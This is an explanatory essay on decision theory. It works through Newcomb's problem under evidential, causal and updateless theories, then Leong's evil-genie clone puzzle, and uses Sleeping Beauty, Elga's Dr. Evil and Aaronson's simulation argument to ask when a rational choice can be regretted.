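# Predictors that copy the chooser, and whether a rational choice can be regretted

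## What does a reliable predictor change about a decision?

Decision theory is the study of how someone ought to choose, given what she believes and what she wants. In an ordinary decision, the facts she is unsure about don't depend on anyone's forecast of her choice. Whether it rains, for example, doesn't depend on whether someone expected her to leave her umbrella at home. For half a century philosophers have studied decisions in which the facts may depend on such a forecast. In these puzzles, a predictor, which may be a person or a thing, reliably forecasts a choice and arranges the situation to fit the forecast before the chooser acts. In some of them the predictor also creates copies of the chooser, so that she can't tell from experience whether she is the original or a copy, and her own choice becomes evidence about which she is. This raises the question of whether someone can choose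 rationally and then rationally wish she had chosen otherwise. The main theories of rational choice disagree even about the oldest predictor puzzle, which involves no copies.

### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a Californian physicist, thought up the puzzle. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard of it through a mutual friend and first published it in 1969, in his essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". The numbers used here come from Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), in which the predictor is right 99% of the time.

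The chooser faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Yesterday the predictor forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing. She knows all these rules. In a restatement he wrote for Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a column in Scientific American, Nozick closed one loophole by specifying that the opaque box stays empty if the predictor expects her to choose by a random event such as a coin toss.

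| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The 99% has to mean that, whichever option she takes, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw it. A good overall record doesn't guarantee this. Scientific American's readers favoured one box by about 5 to 2, and as Slate points out, a predictor could be right more than 70% of the time with such a crowd just by forecasting one-boxing for everybody. But that predictor would fill every box, so anyone who knew the method would take both and collect $1,001,000. Isaac Levi made the general point in 1975, as Schmidtz and Wright note in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008). Even if 90% of the people whom the predictor expects to one-box do so, it doesn't follow that the predictor expected it of 90% of those who one-box.

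### Expected utility, computed two ways

Utility is a number for how much the chooser values an outcome. Assuming she cares only about money and values every dollar equally, a dollar can stand for one unit of utility here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines an act's expected utility as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Under both of the best-known theories of choice, she should pick the act with the highest expected utility, but the theories differ in which probabilities they use to calculate it.

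Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that she should choose the act that would be the best news. For each act A, she weights every possible state of the world S by its probability given that she does A:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S)

The sum runs over the states, which in this case are the two possible forecasts, and u is the utility of the resulting outcome. With a 99% predictor:

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

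V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So a follower of EDT strongly favors taking one box. Many of the readers whose letters Nozick went through for Gardner did this calculation and found that one-boxing comes out ahead once the predictor's accuracy passes 0.5005, barely better than a coin flip. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing stays ahead until the transparent box holds $980,000.

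Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that she should choose the act she expects to cause the best results, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. The forecast is already in the past, and nothing she does at the table will alter it. So she weights each state by its plain probability, the same for both acts:

U(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A and S)

where the states S now have to be ones that her act has no influence over. Let p be her probability that the million is in the box. Then:

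U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Under CDT, taking both boxes comes out exactly $1,000 ahead whatever the value of p. She can therefore rank the options without settling on a p, though she needs one to give either option a definite dollar value.

A causal theorist takes account of some of the evidence her acts provide. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2023) puts causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT) in a single framework, which divides each state into factors the act influences and factors it doesn't. Both theories give the influenced factors probabilities that depend on the act. They differ only on the other factors, where EDT uses the probability given the act and CDT uses the unconditional probability. In Newcomb's problem, the chooser is unsure only about the content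 of the opaque box, which her act doesn't influence, so her decision depends on which of these two probabilities she uses.

Causal theorists have several ways to include causation in the calculation. In a 1972 letter, Robert Stalnaker suggested that the chooser use the probability of a conditional, such as the probability that if she were to take one box, the forecast would have been one box. Since her act has no effect on the forecast, this equals the probability that the forecast was one box. Brian Skyrms and David Lewis later dropped the conditionals and put the causal facts into the descriptions of the states. These versions can give different answers in unusual cases, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy they agree about Newcomb's problem.

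### Dominance, and when to trust it

A shorter argument for taking both boxes doesn't use probabilities. One act dominates another if it leads to a better outcome in every possible state. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing because it pays $1,000 more in each column of the table. If the million is there, she gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it isn't, she gets $1,000 instead of nothing.

However, dominance reasoning is safe only when the states are independent of the acts. A student in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that in both cases she would have more fun not studying, and that she should therefore not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as independent of whether she studies. Suppose she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and 20% if she doesn't, and rates the outcomes at 1 (pass, no fun), −8 (fail,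 no fun), 5 (pass, fun) and −2 (fail, fun). Studying then has an expected value of 0.1 and not studying −0.6, so she should study.

Whether the dominance argument applies depends on what "independent" means. The student's passing depends on her studying in two senses, because studying is evidence that she will pass and also helps to cause it. In Newcomb's problem, the choice is very strong evidence about what the box contains but has no effect on it. One-boxers think this evidence is enough to rule out the dominance argument, as in the exam case, while two-boxers think only causal influence could rule it out.

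Redrawing the table doesn't avoid this problem. Schmidtz and Wright relabel the columns "predictor correct" and "predictor mistaken". Now one-boxing pays $1,000,000 or $0, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither act dominates. The columns have the same probabilities, 99% and 1%, whichever act she chooses, so they look like the independent states that the argument needs. But because the contents of the box are already in place, her act makes the forecast correct or mistaken. The new columns are therefore evidentially independent of her choice but causally dependent on it, while the reverse is true of the old ones.

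Nozick defended the causal reading with a story, which he retells in Gardner. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also produces a scholarly temperament; T had neither. The son would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball. Nozick calls it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should pick baseball because academics in his position are likelier to have the gene. Choosing baseball would change the son's estimate of who his father was, but not who his father actually was.

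The story persuades most people about the son, but it is less clear how much it shows about the boxes. One complaint is that the son already knows he is drawn to scholarship, so he has the bad news before he decides. Ellery Eells generalised this into a defence of EDT, now usually called the tickle defence. He argued that a chooser can feel the pull of her own beliefs and desires before acting, and that once she takes this into account, her act gives her no further evidence about its causes. If he is right, a follower of EDT needn't play baseball, and perhaps needn't one-box either. Isaacs and Levinstein think it unclear whether the defence works in Newcomb's problem. Nozick himself was careful about the analogy, and wrote that someone who offers a clear case as a parallel to a difficult one must also explain why the difficult one is less clear.

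Another argument for taking both boxes involves a friend of the chooser. In the version in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the friend helped prepare the boxes and has agreed to signal which option is better for the chooser. She will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. The chooser already knows what the advice will be, so, the argument goes, she can take both boxes without the signal or the friend.

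This is uncomfortable for a follower of EDT, because she agrees that if she could see inside the box, she would take the extra $1,000 whatever it contained. Her choice would no longer be evidence about the contents. She also knows that a predictor who foresees this will probably have left the box empty. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a variant in which the experimenters will reveal the contents unless she pays them $1, and she pays. In an exercise in the textbook, the demon who runs the game demands £100,000, and according to EDT she should pay that too.

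One-boxers usually leave with more money, and they also have a simple argument about what an expectation is for. A chooser who wants to know how well she will do by taking one box should consider the situations in which she takes one box, and in 99 out of 100 of those the million is there. Isaacs and Levinstein reject evidential decision theory on other grounds, but they grant that, put this way, the policy is far from clearly irrational.

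Nozick found that his friends and students split almost evenly between taking one box and taking both, and many on each side thought the other side silly. Of the first 148 letters to Scientific American that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 were for one box and 37 for both; the rest proposed cheating or rejected the set-up. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, more chose both boxes (39.0%) than one (31.2%).

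### Choosing a plan instead of an act

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), the chooser picks a plan that assigns an act to each possible observation. She picks the plan that looks best before she has observed anything, and then follows it. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, originally proposed the theory for a computer program that knows its own code and has to pick an output given all its memories and sensory data. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) gives each plan f the score EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), where E ranges over the ways things might go, U(E) is how good each would be, and M(f, E) is its probability if she adopts f. When she can't see inside the opaque box, only two plans are worth comparing, taking one box and taking both. Because the forecast tracks the plan, they score $990,000 and $11,000, the same as under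 EDT. The theories differ when she can see inside. A plan of taking one box whatever she sees makes it very likely that she will see a million dollars, so a follower of UDT takes only the million, while a follower of EDT would also take the other $1,000.

### The money left on the table

Suppose the one-boxer opens her box and finds the million. The transparent box still holds $1,000, which she can no longer take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the two-boxer's argument that she would have done better by taking both boxes, even if the predictor could never be wrong. Perhaps, then, she should regret her choice, if only by $1,000. Or perhaps she should regret only that the rules seldom let anyone have both sums, since people who take the $1,000 nearly always find the other box empty. One time in a hundred, the one-boxer gets nothing, and she will then find it harder to forget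 the $1,000 she left behind.

The two-boxer usually finds the opaque box empty. Nozick stressed that someone who accepts the dominance argument expects to end up with only $1,000 and takes both boxes anyway. She can't easily wish she had left the $1,000 behind, since with the opaque box empty she would have got nothing. She may be sorry that the box was empty, or that she is the sort of person for whom the predictor leaves it empty. In an example from the philosopher James Joyce, a two-boxer called Rachel tells Irene, who refused the $1,000 and is rich, that she wishes she had faced Irene's options but still thinks Irene chose badly. Yudkowsky quotes the passage in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* and disagrees. He argues that the predictor paid Irene only for the choice it foresaw, so Rachel envies that choice.

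## What does the evil genie offer, and why do both wishes look like mistakes?

In Newcomb's problem, someone who regrets her choice usually has some consolation. The one-boxer has her million, and the two-boxer knows that one-boxing would have gained her nothing. "The Evil Genie Puzzle", which Chris Leong posted on LessWrong on 25 July 2018, seems to remove these consolations. The chooser makes one of two wishes, and whichever she makes, she seems bound to think a moment later that she should have made the other.

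### The offer

Leong restated the puzzle in a follow-up post, *decision theory with f ed up reference classes*, and argued about it with readers in the comments. In these restatements, a genie lets the chooser make one of two wishes, for a perfect life or for a pelting with rotten eggs. (The follow-up post replaces the perfect life with a million dollars.) The genie has already predicted her wish. If it predicted eggs, it did nothing more. If it predicted the perfect life, it created many clones of her, and each clone seems to herself to be facing the same genie and the same offer. The original gets her perfect life, but the genie tortures the clones, who think exactly as she does and so make the same wish.

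The chooser knows all this, but she doesn't know which person she is, because a clone would also remember a whole life leading up to this moment. She lacks a self-locating belief, which is a belief about who, where or when one is, rather than about what the world is like. In Newcomb's problem the chooser was unsure what was in a box, whereas here she could know every rule the genie follows and still not know which person she is.

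She can mostly infer from her own wish whether she is the original or a clone, because everyone in her position decides as she does. If she wishes for the eggs, so does the original. The genie foresaw this and made no clones, so she must be the original. If she wishes for the perfect life, so does the original, and the genie foresaw that and made many clones who make the same wish. Only one of these people is the original, so she is almost certainly a clone.

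This reasoning requires a very accurate genie. If the genie sometimes wrongly predicted a wish for the perfect life, it would create clones who then wished for eggs, and someone who had just wished for eggs couldn't be sure that she was the original. Even rare mistakes might matter if each one produced hundreds of clones, depending on how much weight she gives to the number of people she might be. The simplest assumption is that the genie is never wrong.

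Leong says the regret comes in the "immediate aftermath", when the chooser has made her wish but has learned nothing else. If she wished for the prize, she is now nearly sure that she is a clone and expects to be tortured. If she wished for the eggs, she knows that she could have had the prize.

### Putting numbers on it

Some illustrative payoffs help show whether both regrets are justified. The genie makes 999 clones if it foresees a wish for the perfect life. The original's perfect life is worth 100 units of utility, a pelting with eggs is worth −10, and torture is worth −1000. The chooser is selfish, meaning she cares only about what happens to the person she turns out to be.

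Leong's restatement omits what would happen to a clone who wished for eggs. The omission is easy to overlook because no clone ever makes that wish, but a clone who wonders whether she made a mistake is wondering about this case. In version A, the genie tortures its clones whatever they wish. In version B, it tortures only the clones who wish for the perfect life, and a clone who wished for eggs would get eggs.

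| | She is the original | She is a clone (version A) | She is a clone (version B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish for the perfect life | 100 | −1000 | −1000 |
| Wish for eggs | −10 | −1000 | −10 |

A follower of EDT uses the probabilities that hold given each wish. Given eggs, she is certainly the original. Given the perfect life, there are 1,000 people she might be, and if she thinks each equally likely, she has one chance in 1,000 of being the original:

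V(eggs) = −10

V(perfect life) = 0.001 × 100 + 0.999 × (−1000) = −998.9

So under EDT she should wish for the eggs, and it makes no difference which version she is in. The versions disagree only about a clone who wishes for eggs, and given that she wishes for eggs there are no clones. The number of clones hardly matters either. With a single clone, the perfect life would be worth (100 − 1000)/2 = −450, which is still far worse than a pelting. (UDT also favours the eggs, provided that her plan has to answer for what happens to the clones.)

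Her argument is the same as the one-boxer's. Everyone who wishes for eggs gets eggs and nothing worse, while 999 of every 1,000 people who wish for the perfect life get torture.

### If the genie tortures its clones whatever they wish

In version A, a clone gets −1000 from either wish. The original gets 100 from the perfect life and −10 from the eggs. So the perfect life is never worse than the eggs, and it is 110 better if the chooser is the original.

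A follower of CDT holds fixed who she is. The genie finished its work before she spoke, and no wish will turn a clone into the original or the original into a clone. Let q be her probability, before wishing, that she is a clone:

U(perfect life) = (1 − q) × 100 + q × (−1000)

U(eggs) = (1 − q) × (−10) + q × (−1000)

Wishing for the perfect life is better by 110 × (1 − q). She should wish for it unless she is certain that she is a clone, in which case it doesn't matter what she wishes. As with the boxes, she can rank her options without settling on a probability.

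A causal theorist will object to wishing for eggs for the same reason Nozick objected to the son picking baseball to avoid bad news about his father. The wish changes the chooser's estimate of who she is, but not who she is.

Someone who wishes for eggs in version A does have a choice to regret, because she knows at once that she is the original and that the other wish would have given her a perfect life. She is worse off than the one-boxer, who at least goes home rich. The reason to wish for the eggs was that doing so would be good news about who she is. Once she has that news, she has no further use for the eggs, but she will still get them.

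Someone who wishes for the perfect life has had terrible news, but it doesn't follow that she chose badly. Given what she now believes, a wish for eggs would have been worth 0.001 × (−10) + 0.999 × (−1000) = −999.01, slightly less than the −998.9 she now expects. If she is a clone, she is unlucky, and a different wish would not have helped her. She can be sorry that she is a clone, or that she met a genie. But regretting the choice means judging that another available act would have been better, and she has no grounds for that judgment.

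Leong argues that someone who wishes for the perfect life learns that she is probably a clone and so regrets the wish. In version A, the regret doesn't follow, because being a clone is bad for her but isn't a reason to have wished for eggs.

### If eggs would have spared the clone

The inference is sound in version B. A clone who wishes for the perfect life gets −1000, but would have got −10 by wishing for eggs. Neither wish now dominates the other, because the perfect life is better by 110 for the original and worse by 990 for a clone. CDT's recommendation therefore now depends on how likely she thinks it is, before wishing, that she is a clone.

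Once she has wished, though, the comparison is easy to work out. If she wished for eggs, she is the original, and the perfect life would have been better by 110. If she wished for the perfect life, there is a 99.9% chance that eggs would have saved her 990, and a 0.1% chance that they would have cost her 110:

0.999 × 990 − 0.001 × 110 = 988.9

So the eggs now look better by about 989. The table gives the same comparison for both versions. A positive number shows how much better the other wish looks once she has made hers.

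| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| After wishing for eggs | 110 | 110 |
| After wishing for the perfect life | −0.11 | 988.9 |

Version B is the only one with a positive number in both rows, so it is the only one in which whichever wish she makes looks like a mistake as soon as she has made it. She can't easily escape this by thinking harder beforehand, because leaning towards either wish gives her a reason to prefer the other.

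The two regrets in version B differ, however. The regret after wishing for the perfect life is about nine times as large, but it rests on the woman's guess about whether she is the original or a clone. She will find out when the torture or the perfect life begins. The 999 clones will then have good reason to regret their wish, by 990 units each, while the original will have none. The woman who wished for eggs already knows that she is the original and exactly what she has missed, and nothing she learns later will lessen her regret.

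In *decision theory with f ed up reference classes*, Leong tries several ways of averaging welfare over the people the chooser might be. All of them favour choosing the eggs, but he thinks none provides an adequate answer to the woman who chose eggs and now wishes she hadn't.

### What would have happened otherwise

All these comparisons hold fixed the genie's forecast and any clones it has already made. This is the causal way to ask what would have happened if she had wished differently. This approach can seem strained when the person asking is a clone, because she was always going to wish as the original did. One might instead ask what would have happened if everyone who decides as she does had decided the other way. The genie would then have foreseen the different choice and acted differently too.

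The woman covered in egg still has her regret after this change. If she had been going to wish for the perfect life, the genie would have made 999 clones, but she would still have been the original, and the original gets the perfect life however many clones there are. She therefore can't defend her choice the way a one-boxer can in Newcomb's problem. A one-boxer who is asked about the $1,000 can reply that if she had been the sort of person to take it, the million wouldn't have been in the box.

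The change matters more for someone who wished for the perfect life and is probably a clone. If everyone who decides as she does had wished for eggs, the genie would never have created her. She can then wish she had decided otherwise even in version A, where eggs would have done nothing for her once she existed. But she would be wishing never to have lived, and it isn't obvious that she would be better off.

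The same ambiguity affects Leong's imperfect version of Parfit's Hitchhiker. In the original, a driver finds someone stranded in the desert and takes her to town only if he foresees that she will pay him when they get there. In Leong's version, the driver can always tell whether she will pay, but 1% of the time he takes her regardless. Leong told a reader that he came up with the genie because he found even this version too hard to think through.

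He describes the two puzzles as opposites. He argues that whatever the hitchhiker does in town, she will approve of it right afterwards. If she refuses to pay, she knows she is among the 1% whom the driver would have rescued anyway, so paying would have been a waste. If she pays, she thinks there is only a 1% chance that the driver would have rescued her if she weren't going to pay. A week later she finds out whether she was in that 1%, and she may regret paying then, but not before.

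A causal theorist would dispute the second half of this. By the time the hitchhiker pays, she is already in town, and keeping her money would not have put her back in the desert. If the forecast stays fixed, she has an immediate reason to regret paying. Leong's contrast works if we let the forecast vary with the choice in both puzzles, but then the clone's complaint about the perfect life is that she exists, not that wishing for eggs would have saved her.

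### Clones she doesn't care about

A natural defense of choosing the eggs is that the chooser might care about her clones. She can then tell herself that she put up with an unpleasant few minutes so that the genie wouldn't create hundreds of people just like her and torture them. If she gives each clone's welfare the same weight as her own, and counts a clone who never exists as zero, the perfect life would have brought a total of 100 − 999 × 1000 = −998,900, against −10 for the eggs, which makes choosing the eggs hard to regret.

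She needs to care only very slightly about the clones for the perfect life to be worse than the eggs. If she gives each clone a fraction w of the weight she gives herself, the perfect life is worse whenever 999,000 × w is more than 110, or when w is above roughly 1/9,000.

Leong responds by replacing the clones with what he calls semi-clones. A semi-clone decides by the same procedure as the original but is otherwise a different person. She might have grown up in another country and have a different personality and different tastes. She only has to reach the same decision as the original in a narrow range of problems. Leong argues that even if a selfish person must care about her clones, she has much less reason to care about her semi-clones. He suggests that readers who still feel some sympathy for them imagine that they have banded together and murdered the chooser's family.

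The genie now makes semi-clones if it foresees a wish for the perfect life. It also has to stop the chooser from working out who she is, since she could tell from a single memory of her childhood. It could replace the semi-clones' memories with the original's, or hide from everyone, including the original, which person she is. The rest of the reasoning is unchanged. If she wishes for eggs, she is the original, and having spared people she doesn't care about is no comfort. If she wishes for the perfect life, she is overwhelmingly likely to be a semi-clone. Leong thinks this gives him the situation he wanted, in which she can't win.

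How well this works depends partly on how the genie handles memories. If it replaces the semi-clones' memories with the original's, they have both her memories and her way of deciding, and it is hard to say why they aren't clones. In a related example, Leong treats semi-clones with replaced memories as having become clones. A chooser who cares about her clones could then care about these too, and she would have her consolation back. Hiding everyone's identity, as Leong does in the follow-up post, avoids this difficulty because the semi-clones remain different people who temporarily don't know who they are.

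Semi-clones are also still people, and a chooser can mind their being in agony without seeing herself in them. With 999 of them at stake, even a very mild concern for strangers would make the eggs look right, which is presumably why Leong adds the murders. His variant requires a chooser who is indifferent to everyone but herself. He could have stipulated that indifference with ordinary clones, and the semi-clones mainly make it easier to believe.

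Caring about the clones also helps only a chooser who thinks a different wish would have meant a different forecast. A causal theorist who loves her clones as much as herself and has just wished for eggs knows that the genie foresaw this and made no clones. She holds that fixed, so she concludes that wishing for the perfect life would have hurt nobody and left her 110 better off. Her love for her clones therefore gives her no reason to be content with the eggs.

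### The same trouble without a genie

One of Leong's readers replied that the puzzle doesn't need clones, prediction or memory loss. In the reader's version, experimenters put ten selfish people to sleep, wake one at random and offer her two buttons. If she presses button 1, she gets a mild electric shock, and everyone goes home. If she presses button 2, she gets a candy bar, and the experimenters wake the other nine in separate rooms and offer each of them the buttons. For these nine, button 1 does nothing and button 2 gives a shock. All ten know the set-up in advance, and the shock is as unpleasant as the candy bar is pleasant.

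Suppose the candy bar is worth 1, the shock is worth −1, and all ten people decide alike. Someone who presses button 1 can infer that she was the first to wake, since otherwise the first person would have pressed button 1 and sent everyone home. Button 2 would have got her the candy bar instead of the shock, which is better by 2. If she presses button 2, so does everybody else, and she has only a one in ten chance of having been first. Her expected payoff is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8. Button 1 would have given her 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.1, which is better by 0.7. Whichever button she presses, she will wish she had pressed the other, just as in version B.

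Leong objected that pressing button 1 shows the chooser woke first only if all the sleepers decide alike. If they don't, the first person may have pressed button 2, and the chooser may be one of the nine who woke later. The sleepers therefore have to be something like semi-clones after all, and the reader agreed. Leong granted that the prediction isn't strictly necessary, but it lets the people the chooser might be exist while the original is still deciding, which he thought made the result more surprising.

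## How likely is it that the person choosing is a copy?

Before she wishes, the woman facing the genie might be a clone. If she follows CDT, she needs to assign a probability to this in version B, where a wish for eggs would spare a clone. That requires a rule for dividing her confidence among the people she might be, and philosophers have disagreed about that rule for about 25 years.

### Sleeping Beauty

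The disagreement is mostly about a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, make her forget that she woke, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this in advance, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she then be that the coin landed heads?

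Halfers answer one half. They argue that Beauty learns nothing new about the coin when she wakes, because she knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once however the coin landed. Thirders answer one third, because if the experimenters repeated the procedure many times, only a third of the wakings would follow heads.

Each answer generalises to a rule. Under the halfer rule, the chooser leaves the probability of each possible world as it was, and splits it equally among the people in that world who share her present experience. (In Beauty's case these are one person at different times.) Under the thirder rule, she first multiplies each world's probability by the number of such people, so that crowded worlds gain at the expense of sparse ones. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, write the thirder rule as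 a ratio:

credence in being in position s = (expected number of people in position s) / (expected number of people in all the positions she might be in)

This rule is also called the self-indication assumption. The name reflects the idea that her own existence is evidence for worlds with more people like her.

The halfer rule is related to the self-sampling assumption, under which she reasons as if she were picked at random from everyone in her world who belongs to some "reference class". The two lead to the same probabilities if the class contains only people with exactly her experience, but can lead to very different ones if the class is broader. Suppose the class is everybody on Earth. The share of people who face the genie is about 1,000 times larger in a world where 1,000 people face it than in a world where one person does. Finding herself in front of the genie therefore favours the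 first world about as strongly as it would for a thirder. The calculations below use the narrow class.

### The odds in front of the genie

Let p be the chance that the original wishes for the perfect life, and N the number of clones the genie makes if she does. The chooser might know p from the genie's records. For example, if half the originals it has met wished for the perfect life, p would be 1/2. The genie is never wrong, so there are two possible worlds. With probability 1 − p, the original wishes for eggs and is the only person. With probability p, she wishes for the perfect life and there are N + 1 people, the original and N clones.

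Under the halfer rule the chooser divides p equally among the N + 1 people:

credence in being a clone = pN / (N + 1)

Under the thirder rule the eggs world gets weight (1 − p) × 1 and the perfect-life world gets p × (N + 1), so the total is 1 + pN:

credence in being a clone = pN / (1 + pN)

With p = 0.5 and N = 999 the rules give very different answers.

| | Halfer rule | Thirder rule |
|---|---|---|
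| She is the original and will wish for eggs | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| She is the original and will wish for the perfect life | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| She is a clone and will wish for the perfect life | 0.4995 | 0.998 |

The halfer's credence never exceeds p, no matter how many clones are added, while the thirder's credence approaches certainty as the number of clones grows, for any p above zero.

The gap affects what a causal theorist should choose in version B. With the payoffs used earlier, she should wish for the perfect life only if her credence in being a clone is below 0.1. If only 1% of originals wish for it, a halfer's credence in being a clone is about 0.01, so she should wish for the perfect life, while a thirder's is about 0.91, so she should ask for the eggs.

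Both rules have uncomfortable results. A thirder who knows that half of all originals wish for eggs must still be 99.9% confident that she herself is about to wish for the perfect life. A halfer has a similar problem if the genie tells her, before she wishes, that she is the original. She then strikes out the bottom row of the table, compares 0.5 with 0.0005, and becomes 99.9% confident that she will wish for eggs, although she knows that half of all originals don't. A thirder told the same thing gives each wish one half, which looks right. David Lewis, who defended the halfer answer in Sleeping Beauty, accepted the matching result there. On his view, Beauty becomes two-thirds confident of heads when she learns that it is Monday, even if the experimenters won't toss the coin until that night.

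The two rules agree if they start from r, the chooser's credence that she herself, whether original or clone, will wish for the perfect life. Under either rule, her credence in being a clone is then r × N / (N + 1). If she feels torn and so thinks herself equally likely to make either wish, both rules give 0.4995. They disagree only about how to get r from p, the statistic about originals. A halfer sets r equal to p, while a thirder sets it higher to allow for all the clones who would be making the same wish.

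Once she has wished, r is 1 or 0, and her credence in being a clone is 0.999 or 0 under both rules. She can tell from her wish which of the two worlds she is in, and halfers and thirders agree on how to divide her confidence within a world. Beauty can't learn how the coin landed in this way, because nothing she does when she wakes is evidence about it.

The rules do differ in when the chooser gets the bad news. If p is one half, a halfer's probability of being a copy rises from 0.4995 to 0.999 when she wishes for the perfect life, so she gets half of the bad news from her wish. A thirder's probability was already 0.998 before she wished. She got nearly all her bad news when she met the genie, and only a wish for eggs would have surprised her.

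### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Both rules divide a world's probability equally among the people in it who share the chooser's experience. But the chooser has a lifetime of memories of being the original, and it isn't obvious why she should consider herself equally likely to be any one of a thousand people. Adam Elga argued that she should in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004).

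In Elga's story, Dr. Evil is safe in a battlestation on the moon and about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message saying that it has made a duplicate of him and put it in a replica of the battlestation, where its experiences match his. It will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes. Dr. Evil does not care about duplicates. Elga thinks he should surrender anyway, because after reading the message he should be as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil.

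Elga's general principle, which he calls Indifference, is that two positions deserve equal credence if they belong to the same possible world and feel the same from the inside. A reader of this sentence needn't give equal credence to being a brain in a vat that seems to be reading it, because the vat belongs to a different possible world. Halfers and thirders can both accept Indifference because it applies only to positions within one world, and they disagree only about how to weigh one world against another.

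His argument involves a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers duplicate him and toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. They make the duplicate however the coin lands, and the next morning both men wake in matching rooms. Al could be in any of four positions: the original or the duplicate, after heads or after tails. Elga makes three claims about how confident Al should be of heads:

- On waking, he should be 10% confident, because he has learned nothing about the coin.
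- If he then learned that he was the original, he should stay at 10%, because the coin had no bearing on the duplication.
- If he learned instead that he was either the original after heads or the duplicate after tails, he should still stay at 10%.

By the second claim, "original after tails" is nine times as likely as "original after heads", and by the third, so is "duplicate after tails". The two tails positions therefore have a probability of 45% each, and the two heads positions have 5% each, so Al should be 50% confident that he is the duplicate.

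Elga defends the third claim with a variant of the case in which the researchers let only one man wake, the original after heads or the duplicate after tails, and leave the other in a coma. Whoever wakes can work out that he is in one of those two positions. Elga says that he should still be 10% confident of heads, because he knew all along that somebody would wake up feeling just like this. If Al were entitled to trust his memories, he would announce with relief, "I made it!" But the duplicate would say the same, so Al could have predicted the night before that whoever woke would be sure of heads, which had only a 10% chance.

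This argument is persuasive, but it may assume what it sets out to prove. Suppose that, before considering that he woke, Al thinks his memories make him 90% likely to be the original. Then waking is evidence about the coin. "Original after heads" gets 0.9 × 0.1 and "duplicate after tails" gets 0.1 × 0.9, so the probability of heads is 50%. It is 10% only if Al first thought he was equally likely to be either man. Elga mentions a milder view, which he credits to the philosopher Jim Pryor, on which Al's memories are still slight evidence that he is the original, so his probability for heads ends up slightly above 10%. Elga rejects this view, but someone who holds it will not accept that waking was uninformative.

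In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) objects to the principle itself. He thinks that indifference principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty. Al faces a risk with the coin because he knows its chance of heads. He hasn't been told any chance of his being the original, and lacking a reason to favour either answer doesn't give him a reason to put each at exactly one half. Weatherson also objects that such principles tend to produce incoherent views in paradoxical cases, such as one with infinitely many duplicates. If Dr. Evil gave the same positive credence to being each duplicate, the total would be infinite, and if he gave each zero, the total would be zero.

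Elga keeps the principle, but he admits to discomfort at the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, all sharing his experiences and all facing torture if they surrendered. When he read the message, he would conclude that he was probably one of these brains and refuse to surrender. The Defense Force could respond by making thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil by making millions.

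The genie puzzle requires a much weaker assumption than Indifference. In version B, the woman who has wished for the perfect life has reason to regret it if she thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that she is a clone. Someone who rejects equal division could still accept that the chance is that high. To avoid the regret, she would have to be over 90% confident that she is the original while knowing that 999 other people with the same memories were just as confident and wrong.

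### When the predictor works by copying the chooser

In the genie's case the copies come after the forecast. But a predictor might need a copy to make the forecast, which would affect even the original Newcomb's problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested this in a blog post, *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* (2005). Someone facing the boxes might choose for any reason. Aaronson imagines her remembering a hated camp counsellor, counting the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", finding an odd number, and taking one box because one is odd. He argues that a predictor who can foresee that must be able to foresee everything else about her, and so must be running a simulation detailed enough to be another copy of her. She then can't tell whether she is the original or the copy inside the predictor.

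A causal theorist who accepts this has a reason to take one box. If she is the simulation, her choice does affect the opaque box, because the predictor fills it on seeing her take one. If she is the real person, leaving the other box costs her $1,000 as usual. With a credence of one half in each:

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

in favour of one box. She hardly needs the one half. Any credence above about one in a thousand that she is the simulation is enough. Nor does it matter whether she is a halfer or a thirder, because the predictor runs one simulation in every possible world and both rules give one half.

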